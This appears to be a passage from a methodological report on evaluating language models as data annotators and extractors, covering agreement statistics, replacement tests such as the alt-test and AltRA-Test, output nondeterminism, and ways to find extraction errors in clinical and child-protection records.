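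These scores are averages over fields, not kappas. The measure depends on the type of field. For example, numbers are scored by plain accuracy and free text by similarity in meaning. The researchers used the same measures for models and people, which makes the two columns easier to compare.

The model's score was never more than five points from human agreement, and both were highest for neurodegenerative disease and lowest for Dutch reports on soft-tissue tumours. Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the task often limits scores more than the models do. This is plausible for fields such as the reason for a pathology request in the Dutch soft-tissue reports, where the model scored 0.48 and people scored 0.47.

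Ambiguity can't explain every low score, though. On whether a sarcoma report described necrosis (dead tissue), people agreed at 0.88 but the best model scored only 0.62, so most of those reports must have been clear enough for a trained reader. The comparison also favoured the model, because the researchers compared it with the consensus but compared people with each other, and because they picked the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt using the same reports. Its small leads on melanoma and soft-tissue tumours are therefore weak evidence that it was better than an annotator. The human agreement scores were also uncertain, since they often came from a small subset of reports.

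### AI incident reports

Annotators of AI incidents have to judge who was harmed, how badly and why, often from a few news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes a system in which a model searches incident reports for cases that fit a precise question. One question was about injuries or property damage involving self-driving vehicles, and another was about chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The model classified each incident by whether its subject matched the question, whether the harmful event matched, and therefore whether the incident was a full match.

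The researchers checked the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by treating it as one more annotator alongside three people for vehicles and four for chatbots. They calculated kappa for every pair, so both columns below compare one annotator with another.

| Decision | Model with people, mean kappa | People with each other, mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles: harmful event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
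| Vehicles: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: harmful event | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. It did much worse on harmful events involving vehicles, a weakness in one part of the final decision that could not be seen from agreement on the decision itself. The researchers call the exercise a sanity check, and the evidence is limited because there were only three or four model-human pairs per question and the method section gives the sample size only as "up to k" incidents of each kind. One pair also agreed perfectly on full matches for chatbots, which the researchers say could mean that someone had seen the model's labels.

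MIT's pilot for its AI Incident Tracker is even smaller, with two reviewers classifying ten incidents. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models agreed with the consensus on severity better than the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low. On risk level, four of the eight models had negative kappas.

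The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added to the prompt, Opus matched or exceeded human agreement on all five classifications. But the researchers had developed the clarifications using the same ten incidents, and MIT plans to set aside other incidents for a later test.

Ten incidents can be enough to reveal a serious problem. When half of the models do worse than chance on one field, the instructions probably need work, and reading ten disagreements closely may be enough to find out what is wrong with them. But ten incidents are too few to show that a model is as good as a person. If a model matches the consensus on nine of ten, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate is about 60% to 98%, and for seven of ten it is about 40% to 89%. The severity field has 100 ratings, but they aren't independent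 because they come from the same ten incidents.

People also struggle with these fields when no model is involved. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had two people code 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and measured their agreement on a random 150 before any discussion. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (how the system or the people around it went wrong). Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on whether the coders had recorded a plausible worst case.

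Agreement on failure modes is below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80, so the researchers treat every finding that depends on those codes as provisional. These findings include one of their main results, that child-related harms occur more often with problems of context, governance and misuse than with defects in the model. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing the most common failure mode, violation of contextual norms (398 incidents), from failure to comply with governance rules. A model tested against these labels could be marked wrong for choosing a category that one of the two coders had also chosen.

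### Shared errors and hidden fields

Annotators can agree closely and still share errors, as when both count the grandmother in the example record as a caregiver. Training people together makes their answers more alike whether or not the rule they learn is correct. Two models that learned from similar text may also misread a phrase in the same way, so agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between people who worked independently.

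Researchers can also raise agreement by making a field less informative. Stoll and colleagues originally used three categories: lack of cooperation, cooperation, and no evidence. The experts found it hard to separate the last two, so the researchers merged them, and the model's kappa with the consensus rose from 0.65 to 0.76. The merged field works for finding uncooperative parents, but it no longer distinguishes a father who worked well with the agency from one the report barely mentions.

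An average over many fields can hide one with low agreement. If 19 fields have a kappa of 0.95 and the twentieth has 0.10, the mean is still 0.91. In the melanoma reports, the best model averaged 0.81 and people averaged 0.76. But on whether a patient had more than one primary melanoma, the model scored 0.57 and people 0.80. Its high average came partly from other fields, such as cancer in the lymph nodes, where it scored 0.92 and people 0.60. A researcher who wants to count patients with more than one primary melanoma needs the score for that field.

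## Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

A high F1 or kappa doesn't by itself show that a model can do an annotator's job. An F1 of 0.80 is poor if trained people reach 0.95 against the same labels, and excellent if they reach 0.70. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no agreed score at which a model is good enough to replace a person.

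A model's score can look different when compared with human performance on the same task. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models agreed only moderately with people on which passages to mark in a text, but the best models agreed with people about as much as crowdworkers agreed with each other. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports high agreement with human reviewers and time savings of more than 90%, but recommends using the system to complement human review.

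### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, compares the model with each human annotator in turn and needs at least three people who have labelled the same records. Suppose A, B and C have each filled in one field for 100 records. The researchers leave out A and check, record by record, whether A's label or the model's is closer to the labels of B and C. If B, C and the model all entered "yes" and A entered "no", the model is closer. If A and the model entered the same answer, they tie. For numbers, closeness is measured by the typical distance from the other annotators' values, and for free text by a similarity score.

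| Result | Records | Difference *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Model closer | 20 | −1 |
| A closer | 15 | +1 |
| Tie | 65 | 0 |

The mean difference is (15 − 20) / 100 = −0.05, slightly in the model's favour. The researchers then calculate

*t* = (mean of *d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences (0.592 here), *n* is the number of records, and *ε* (epsilon) is an allowance for the model's lower cost. With *ε* = 0.1, *t* is (−0.05 − 0.1) / 0.0592, or about −2.5. If the model were really worse than A by the full allowance, a result this favourable would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the *p*-value is 0.006.

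The researchers repeat this for B and C. Each extra test adds a chance of a false win, so they apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false. For three annotators and a 5% limit, the *p*-values are sorted from lowest to highest and compared with thresholds of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold counts as a win, and so do all the smaller ones. If the three values are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.20, the model beats two of the three annotators and passes, because it has to beat at least half of them.

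The model was at least as close as A on 85 of the 100 records. Averaging this share over all the annotators gives the "average advantage probability", which can be used to compare models.

### Choosing the allowance

The choice of *ε* can decide the result. These are the figures for the comparison with A.

| *ε* | *t* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | −1.69 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | −2.53 | 0.006 |
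| 0.2 | −4.22 | below 0.001 |

With no allowance, the model's small lead could easily be luck. With *ε* = 0.05, the *p*-value is below the usual 0.05 but above even the loosest corrected threshold. With *ε* = 0.2, the model would still beat A if the counts were reversed, with A closer on 20 records and the model on 15.

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting *ε* to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts, with lower values when the annotators often disagree. They reason that experts are expensive and reliable, so replacing them saves more. But an agency often pays for experts because mistakes have serious consequences, which is a reason to set *ε* lower. The researchers accept that the consequences of mistakes can justify a different value. When they varied *ε* for four models, nearly every model passed on every dataset with *ε* above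 0.3, and nearly every one failed with *ε* below 0.05. A project team should therefore fix *ε* before it sees any results.

A model can pass the test without any allowance. In *LEXam* (2025), a group of models and three legal experts graded the same 50 answers to law exam questions. Each expert was left out in turn, and the models' combined grade was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, so the models beat all three experts on this measure.

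The original experiments covered six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets, such as restaurant reviews and photographs of skin lesions. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. On two of them, no model passed with a plain prompt and no examples.

### A model that always answers "no"

The basic version of the test can pass a model that never detects a rare condition. Suppose 5 of 100 files mention a firearm, all three annotators label every file correctly, and the model always enters "no". The model ties with each annotator on 95 files and loses on 5, so the mean difference is 0.05. With *ε* = 0.1, *t* is −2.3 and each *p*-value is about 0.012. All three comparisons still count as wins for the model after the correction, so it passes.

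Calderon and colleagues noticed this weakness in a dataset where 89% of the majority labels were the top score. They correct for it by weighting each record by the inverse of how common its label is. In the firearm example, the 5 files with firearms then count as much in total as the 95 without. The weighted difference is 0.5, and the model fails at any sensible *ε*. However, the result now depends heavily on five files. By the researchers' formula, the 100 weighted files are equivalent to only 19 equally weighted ones, so a project testing a rare condition needs to find more positive cases.

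### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires each annotator to label many of the same records, which large projects often can't arrange. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people each judge ten pairs of texts. Ten judgements are too few to test each person separately, so the paper reported only the advantage probability.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that removes this requirement. Its authors include all three inventors of the alt-test. The new test needs at least three human labels per record, but they can come from different people on each record. It works by bootstrapping:

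1. Draw a random sample of records, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each sampled record, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of this three-label panel in which the model's label replaces one of the human labels.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones.
5. Repeat this several hundred times.

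The model passes if the mixed alpha, plus a margin, is higher than the human alpha in at least 95% of the repetitions. The calculation does not use the annotators' identities, so an agency could have ten caseworkers label files in changing groups of three.

For panels of three, the standard margin is

0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

If the human alpha is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panels must stay above about 0.67. If the human alpha is only 0.40, the margin grows to 0.06. In both cases, the mixed panels can have up to 10% more disagreement than the human panels. The model's own disagreement with people can exceed that limit, because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel is still two people. If the model uses each label as often as people do, it can disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. For example, if two people disagree on 20% of records,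 the model can disagree with a person on nearly 23%, provided there are enough records to show that the true rate isn't higher.

In simulations where the correct labels were known, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test with 200 records, as did about 1% of the less accurate models. With 100 records, 88% of the more accurate models passed. On yes-or-no fields, only 82% of the more accurate models passed even with 200 records, so 100 records may be too few for many fields in a case-record schema.

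Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every format, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). When the researchers counted each model's best prompt for each dataset, models passed in 95 (47%). This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because trying up to five prompts on the same records gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

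Whether a model passed depended heavily on the dataset. Every model passed at rating restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging how lonely the writer of a text was, although people agreed on that almost perfectly (alpha 0.90). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of the 17 it could process. Models that passed with 300 records needed about 115 on average to pass. None of the datasets involved filling in fields from case records, so these pass rates can't be used to predict how often models would pass on clinical notes or child-protection files.

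On one image dataset with independent correct answers, 9 of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those 9 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The two tests can still disagree. On nine datasets that suited both, they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases, with the alt-test's *ε* set at 0.1. On irony detection, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the alt-test none. On the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test passed four and the alt-test nine. These datasets have no independent answers to show which test was right, so a project should choose its test in advance, as it does with *ε*.

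### The Statistical Turing Test and equivalence

Both tests above are non-inferiority tests, in which a model passes if it isn't worse than people by more than a set margin. In an equivalence test, a model also fails if it is better than people by more than the margin. If the human alpha is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, and there are enough records to measure alpha precisely, a model needs an alpha of at least 0.67 to pass a non-inferiority test and an alpha between 0.67 and 0.73 to pass an equivalence test.

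| Alpha with the model in the panel | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.69 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.76 | Pass | Fail |

A non-inferiority test suits most extraction, because it isn't a problem if a model reads report dates more consistently than people do. An equivalence test is useful when the variation between people is itself the subject, such as in a study of how differently caseworkers judge the same family, because a model that smoothed out those differences would spoil the data.

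He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed an equivalence test called the Statistical Turing Test. They replace each human annotator in turn with the model, calculate alpha for each altered group, and compare the average with the alpha of the all-human group. The equivalence margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items, multiplied by a fraction that the researchers choose.

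GPT-4o mini passed the test when it rated films (*p* = 0.004) but not when it judged whether politicians' statements were true (*p* = 0.155). In the second task, the test couldn't establish equivalence, but this doesn't show that the model behaved differently from people, since alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model. Random labels also failed, but came closer to passing than the model did (*p* = 0.092). The groups had 43 annotators who barely agreed, so replacing one of them hardly changed alpha, whatever labels the replacement gave.

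The *p*-values also depend on the number of bootstrap samples, which researchers can increase without labelling more records. For the films, the *p*-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose. AltRA-Test has an equivalence version without this problem, but it needs many records. In simulations with 300 records, only 52% of models that were exactly as accurate as people passed it.

### The limits of a pass

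Even a mediocre model may pass the test if the human annotators it is compared with are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. Passing also means only that the model can replace one annotator, and it may still be much worse than several people who adjudicate their disagreements.

If human annotators hardly agree, even random labels can pass the test. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that gave random labels never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. The same may happen with real data. In a dataset of speech-quality ratings with a human alpha of 0.05, all seven models passed with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That is a minimum for the test to be meaningful, and most uses of a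 table require much higher agreement.

None of these tests can detect an error that the model shares with the human annotators, such as counting the grandmother in the example record as a caregiver. If the annotators all make that error, a model that follows the codebook will score lower. When Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who shared a bias that the model didn't have, about 9% of the more accurate models failed.

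A model can also pass overall despite poor results for a minority of annotators. The chatbot-safety dataset has labels from 123 people and records their age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B passed separately within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three all narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, though with 13 tests per model, some narrow failures are likely by chance. In case-record work, the groups might be nurses and social workers who read the same file differently.

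The same can happen with a minority of records. In the Sydney study of injecting drug use, Llama 3.3 missed a much larger share of the older patients who injected drugs than of the younger ones. A random sample of 100 records could include too few older patients to affect the result, so researchers interested in older patients should test the model on them separately.

### When there is only one expert

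Some projects have only one trusted specialist and can't find two more. Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified annotators and checking whether the model matches the expert more closely than they do. In the Sydney study, where one researcher labelled every summary, a few nurses could also label 100 of them. If the model passed, the hospital would know it was an acceptable substitute for a nurse, but not whether it was as good as the researcher. Weak recruits would again make the test easier to pass.

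The allowance can be generous. On the endometriosis reports, the best model made nearly nine times as many errors as the research assistant, but their reported accuracies differ by only 0.124. This is less than the *ε* of 0.15 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for skilled annotators, so the model would probably pass at that value, given how much the reports varied, but it would fail with *ε* = 0.1.

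### Schemas with many fields

A pass applies only to the field tested, because a model can be good at one field and bad at another. On the photographs of skin lesions, every model that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on features of colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports similar variation among models that graded students' answers on 103 criteria. For 90 of the criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test. But only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations tested (42%) passed, so using one model and prompt for every criterion would probably have failed on many of them.

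Some researchers pool the fields instead. For *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), three people answered 38 yes-or-no questions about each of ten descriptions of a picture. GPT-4o passed a single test on all 380 answers with *ε* = 0.1, and the researchers then used the model to fill in 19,532 values. The result may hold for the average question, but with ten answers per question, it can't show which of the 38 the model got wrong.

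Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each domain, with one correction across all the *p*-values. The same approach works for fields, but it becomes demanding for large schemas. With three annotators, the 185 endometriosis fields would give 555 comparisons, and the *p*-value of 0.006 from the worked example would count as a win only if about nine in ten of the other comparisons had *p*-values at least as low. The researchers call testing hundreds of domains an open problem.

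Labelling is less of an obstacle, since three people reading 100 records can fill in every field for each one. A project can limit the formal test to the few fields its conclusions depend on and report which of them passed. Fields that are blank in most records need the same care as rare conditions, because a model that always returns null will tie with human annotators on nearly every record.

A project that tries several models or prompts should test the chosen one again on new records, since the best of 50 attempts may have passed by chance. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt, the codebook or the model version.

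## Repeatability, and finding errors without a full human check

A model that passes such a test may still fill in the same record differently the next day. Once it has processed thousands of records, someone also has to find the wrong cells without rereading every file.

### Why identical requests give different answers

One cause is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that for domestic violence in the example record, the model gives null a probability of 60% and "no" a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "no" in about two of every five runs. At 0, it always picks the most probable token, which is null.

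Even at temperature 0, answers can vary, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order of additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but customers can't control which batch their request joins. A fixed random seed doesn't help, because it only makes the sampling repeatable.

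According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the output when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. One changed token can then affect the rest of the row, because the model bases each token on what it has already written.

Caching can also change a model's answer to an identical request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, so batches couldn't vary. Reusing stored calculations for the start of a prompt could still change the answer, whereas runs without the cache matched token for token. This matters for extraction, where thousands of requests begin with the same instructions.

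Organisations that run a model on their own computers have more control. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical uses of language models, found no instability at temperature 0 in three of four local models. The fourth scored 0.027 on its instability measure, and a model hosted by a provider scored 0.023. Some software gives the same result in any batch, but it is slower.

### Measuring stability

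A project can measure repeatability by running the same records several times with nothing changed and calculating, for each field, how often two runs agree. The share of cells on which all runs agree depends on the number of runs. If a model returns null for a cell 90% of the time and 0 otherwise, two runs agree 82% of the time, but five runs all agree only 59% of the time.

The project can write several versions of the same prompt and compare the model's answers. If the answers differ in 6% of cells between two versions and in 5% between two runs of the same version, the wording probably makes little difference.

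Testing a model update requires a fixed set of records with reference labels. The project should count both the cells the update corrects and the cells where it introduces errors, because an update that corrects 30 of 1,000 cells and spoils 30 others leaves overall accuracy unchanged. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change a model without changing its name. OpenAI supplies a code called a system fingerprint that helps customers notice such changes. A project that stores this code with each row, along with the date, prompt and settings, can find the affected rows later.

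A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong, as with the driver's licence in the Slovak judgments. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) therefore treats consistency and correctness separately.

Taking the majority answer of several runs makes a model's output more repeatable but not always more accurate. If each run has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no cell, the majority of five independent runs is right 84% of the time, but if that chance is 30%, the majority is right 16% of the time.

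### Four prompts for French custody decisions

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to extract custody arrangements from decisions by French appeal courts. One field recorded where the child would live after the appeal, and another recorded the arrangement under the trial court's ruling. Zambrano labelled 500 rulings and compared the labels with the model's answers under four prompts. Third-year law students also labelled some of the rulings.

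| Annotator | Kappa, appeal-court outcome | Kappa, trial-court outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Law students | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Model, prompt 1 (337 tokens) | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Model, prompt 2 (624 tokens) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Model, prompt 3 (553 tokens) | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Model, prompt 4 (1,403 tokens) | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Zambrano describes the students' kappas as agreement between annotators, but the published counts fit agreement with the reference labels, so the rows are comparable.

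For the appeal court's decision, the prompt made little difference and the model did about as well as the students. The trial court's decision was harder, because a judgment may recount several earlier rulings and the annotator has to work out which one was in force. The model beat the students on this task with every prompt, but its kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. It found 51 of the 82 joint custody cases with prompt 1 and 73 with prompt 2.

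Zambrano used prompt 1 for the full dataset, although it had the lowest kappa on the trial-court field. The study tested stability only across prompts and did not run any prompt twice, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the differences.

### Rule checks

The easiest way to find errors is with a program that looks for impossible or contradictory values. It can check that the number of ages equals the number of children, or that nobody marked as a current injector is also marked as never having injected.

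Rules can also test the wording of an answer. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B copy out diagnoses of substance use disorders from 919,783 notes on US veterans. Their program rejected any extraction that lacked an expected term, such as "disorder", or contained a forbidden one, such as "denies" or "rule out". It removed 81,368 of 622,551 extractions, or 13%.

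Such rules also reject correct answers. "Years" was on the forbidden list, so the program would drop "alcohol use disorder, in remission for two years". Mahbub and colleagues accepted this because a missed diagnosis leaves the patient's existing codes unchanged, whereas a false one could lead to stigma or the wrong treatment. They don't report how many of the rejected extractions were correct.

Like format checks, these rules miss plausible wrong values, such as the 0 for earlier reports in the faulty row.

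### Quotations from the record

Checking that a quoted passage appears in the record is a stricter test. In the sarcoma project described earlier, the system failed to fill about 0.5% of 1.3 million cells. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* attributes 60.9% of these failures to quotations that weren't in the source, and another 24.3% to values that the schema didn't allow.

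The check shows only that the quoted words appear in the source text. In a sample of 100 abstracts, 56 values that had passed it disagreed with the human reference. The reviewers thought the cell should have been empty for 34 of these, and chose a different value for the other 22. A genuine quotation may describe a different tumour, or a period that starts from the wrong event. Only 27 of 39 answers on the location of the primary tumour were right.

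Quotations also can't reveal omissions, because a null has no passage to check. In the faulty row, the null for firearms would pass.

Mahbub and colleagues used a looser version, in which a program searched each note for a passage similar in meaning to the extraction. This removed another 9,457 extractions, or 1.5% of the original total. Some came from notes with almost no content, such as "consult completed", for which the model had still produced a diagnosis for every substance. These invented diagnoses affected rare conditions most. The check removed about a third of the extractions for inhalants but under 1% of those for alcohol.

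### Agreement among several models

If several models read the same record, a mistake that only one makes shows up as a disagreement. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, applied this to 30 German outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis, accepting a value if at least two of three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini) gave it.

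| | Differences from the reference, of 540 values | Judged to be true errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 60 | Not assessed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | Not assessed |
| o3-mini | 52 | Not assessed |
| Two of three models | 36 | 8 (1.48%) |
| Neurologists | 22 | 11 (2.0%) |

The researchers reviewed each difference from the reference and did not count it as an error if the report could justify it. They also accepted dates within a month of the reference. The gap between 8 and 11 true errors could easily be due to chance. Before the review, the models differed from the reference more often than the neurologists did, so the claim that the models and neurologists are about equal depends on the researchers' judgements.

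Other choices affected the comparison too. The neurologists' answers had helped to form the reference, which favours them, but the researchers had revised the prompt over nine rounds on the same 30 reports, which favours the models. They also excluded three values on which no two models agreed and 13 fields that the reports seldom mentioned, although models are especially likely to invent values for such fields.

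The vote removed fewer errors than it would have if the models had made their mistakes independently. With independent mistakes and the individual error rates in the table, two or more models would be wrong about the same value in roughly 17 of 540 cases. The consensus was wrong in 36, so the models often shared mistakes, or disagreed with the reference for the same reason, and a vote can't catch those errors.

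### Confidence scores

Many providers return the probability of each token, which a project can use to calculate a confidence score. A common method averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, but this can hide a single low-probability token. If a date has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, the average, converted back to a probability, is 0.73. The lowest probability, here 0.40, is often more informative.

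*Beyond Logprobs* compared four kinds of confidence score on invoices, where GPT-4o got about 27% of fields wrong. It rated each kind by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the score | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's own rating of its confidence | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities, averaged | 0.71 |
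| Agreement among five repeated answers | 0.74 |
| Trained program combining 40 signals | 0.93 |

The first three are weak because they mostly measure how sure the model is of its output. A model that clearly reads "7/02/2018" in a faulty scan will give that date a high probability even if the original document has a different one. Constrained decoding can also inflate probabilities. In the earlier example, blocking null raised the probability of 0 from 6% to 60%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also finds that rounding and other computing differences affect the probabilities as well as the final text.

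The 40 signals included the quality of the scan and the two-prompt comparison described earlier. If a value appears only when the prompt names the field, the model may have made up the value, or it may have missed an inconspicuous field under the other prompt. A bad scan can lead to the same mistake under both prompts. Adding the second prompt to the other signals raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928, a small gain on a test set of 267 fields. Training the program also required about 1,000 labelled fields.

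The paper reports that sending the 20% of values with the lowest confidence scores to a person leaves the rest 99.1% accurate, which is arithmetically impossible. Even if all of those values were wrong, errors equal to nearly 7% of all values would remain in the other 80%, so its accuracy couldn't exceed about 92%. A person would have to review at least 26% of the values for the rest to reach 99.1%.

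### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read the record along with the first model's answers and look for mistakes. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, tried this on contracts at the software company Box. The first model's values matched the reference in 73.3% of cases, which rose to 80.5% after the second model's corrections. On hard cases the match rate rose from 61.1% to 76.6%. These are net gains, so they don't show how many correct values the second model changed to incorrect ones.

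Mahbub and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to review diagnoses that a first model had extracted from notes but that had no matching code in the patient's structured data. A clinical psychologist checked the reviews for 100 randomly chosen notes and agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 87.67% of these diagnoses (AC1 0.80). Overall, gpt-oss-20b was somewhat lenient, as the first model's F1 on the 100 notes was 0.82 when scored against its answers and 0.78 against the psychologist's.

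Planting errors is a more direct test. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, put wrong dates, swapped rows and columns, and unrelated sentences into a table that a person had extracted from ten documents. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the table with the documents, and it found 2 of 39 errors. It missed nine of ten wrong publication dates and all the swaps, and cited page numbers in support of the swapped cells.

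Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and it had to check many fields across five long documents at a time. Current models may do much better, especially when given one record and a few fields per request. The reviewers in the other two studies had more success, but those studies used the extraction models' natural errors, so they don't give a comparable detection rate.

An agency can run the same test on its own reviewer by taking rows that people have carefully checked, planting the kinds of error its extraction model makes, and counting both the errors the reviewer finds and the correct cells it rejects. The planted errors should include omissions and subtle misreadings, such as counting the grandmother as a caregiver, because swapped dates alone would make the test too easy.

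### Flagged and unflagged stroke records

Kim and colleagues combined several checks on 1,166 Korean stroke records. A program first tested whether each value was allowed, for example whether a stroke severity score lay between 0 and 42. For each value, the system then found the three most similar passages in the note and asked the model to confirm or correct its answer. If no passage was similar enough, the system sent the record to a person. Finally, it compared each completed row with 200 validated older rows and flagged those that looked unusual.

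Two clinicians reviewed all the flagged records and a random sample of the others.

| Group | Reviewed | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unlike earlier rows | 93 | 58 (62%) |
| Flagged by the fallback | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Not flagged | 182 | 7 (3.8%) |

A flagged record was about 17 times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one. The 3.8% error rate in the unflagged sample implies about 41 faulty records among the roughly 1,059 unflagged ones, so the flags caught 69 of roughly 110 faulty records, or 63%. Because the sample contained only seven errors, the number of faulty unflagged records could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 82.

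A correctly extracted row may be flagged because the patient has a rare combination of conditions. A false "yes" for hypertension, however, looks normal because most of these patients have it.

Of the errors the clinicians identified, 45% came from ambiguous descriptions, 28% from complicated statements about time, 18% from abbreviations and 9% from hallucination. Searching for invented quotations would mainly help with the hallucinations.

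Kim and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 64.9% before any checks to 74.8% after the rules, 86.0% after the passage check and 97.0% after human review. The final rise to 97.0% doesn't fit the review results. If 14% of records were still wrong before the review, about 163 records had errors, and correcting the 76 that the clinicians found would raise accuracy to only about 93%. If 14% of fields were wrong instead, far more than 3.8% of unflagged records should have contained an error.

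### Deciding what to review

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Let *q* be the chance that a record contains an error, *r* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the cost of a missed error and *R* the cost of reviewing one record. The project should review the record if

*q* × *r* × *L* > *R*, or equivalently *q* > *R* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose reviewing a record costs $5, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $100. Review is then worthwhile above an error rate of 5 / (0.8 × 100), or 6.25%. With the error rates from the stroke study, a hospital would review both flagged groups but not the unflagged records. If a missed error costs $200, the threshold falls to about 3.1%. The unflagged records have an error rate of 3.8%, so the hospital would review every record.

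The same formula works for single cells, and the threshold can differ between fields. Finding one missed firearm may justify reading hundreds of files, while finding a report date that is off by a day may not justify reading any.

The value of *q* has to come from checked records, because a model's stated confidence of 95% doesn't mean that 5% of such values are wrong. The project can sort a labelled sample into bands by confidence score, measure the error rate in each band, and use those rates to choose the cut-off. It has to repeat this after changing the model or the type of record, because the same score may then correspond to a different error rate.

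Unflagged records still need random checks, because there is no other way to estimate how many errors the flags miss. The error rate among all reviewed records can't be applied to the full set unless each group is weighted by its true size. In the stroke study, 76 of the 289 reviewed records (26%) had errors, but the weighted estimate for the full set is about 9%.

Kim and colleagues expect that in routine use, clinicians would need to review only the 8% to 9% of records that the system flags. This would save time, but the hospital would lose its only evidence about errors in the other 91% or so. Checking even 20 randomly chosen unflagged records a month would cover 240 a year, enough to notice a large rise in errors. To avoid anchoring, the reviewer should fill in the data for these records before seeing the model's answers.

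## What extraction errors do to counts and statistical findings

Suppose an agency has 10,000 records, of which 500 (5%) describe domestic violence. A model finds 90% of these cases and correctly answers "no" for 97% of the other records.

| | Domestic violence | No domestic violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "yes" | 450 | 285 | 735 |
| Model says "no" | 50 | 9,215 | 9,265 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

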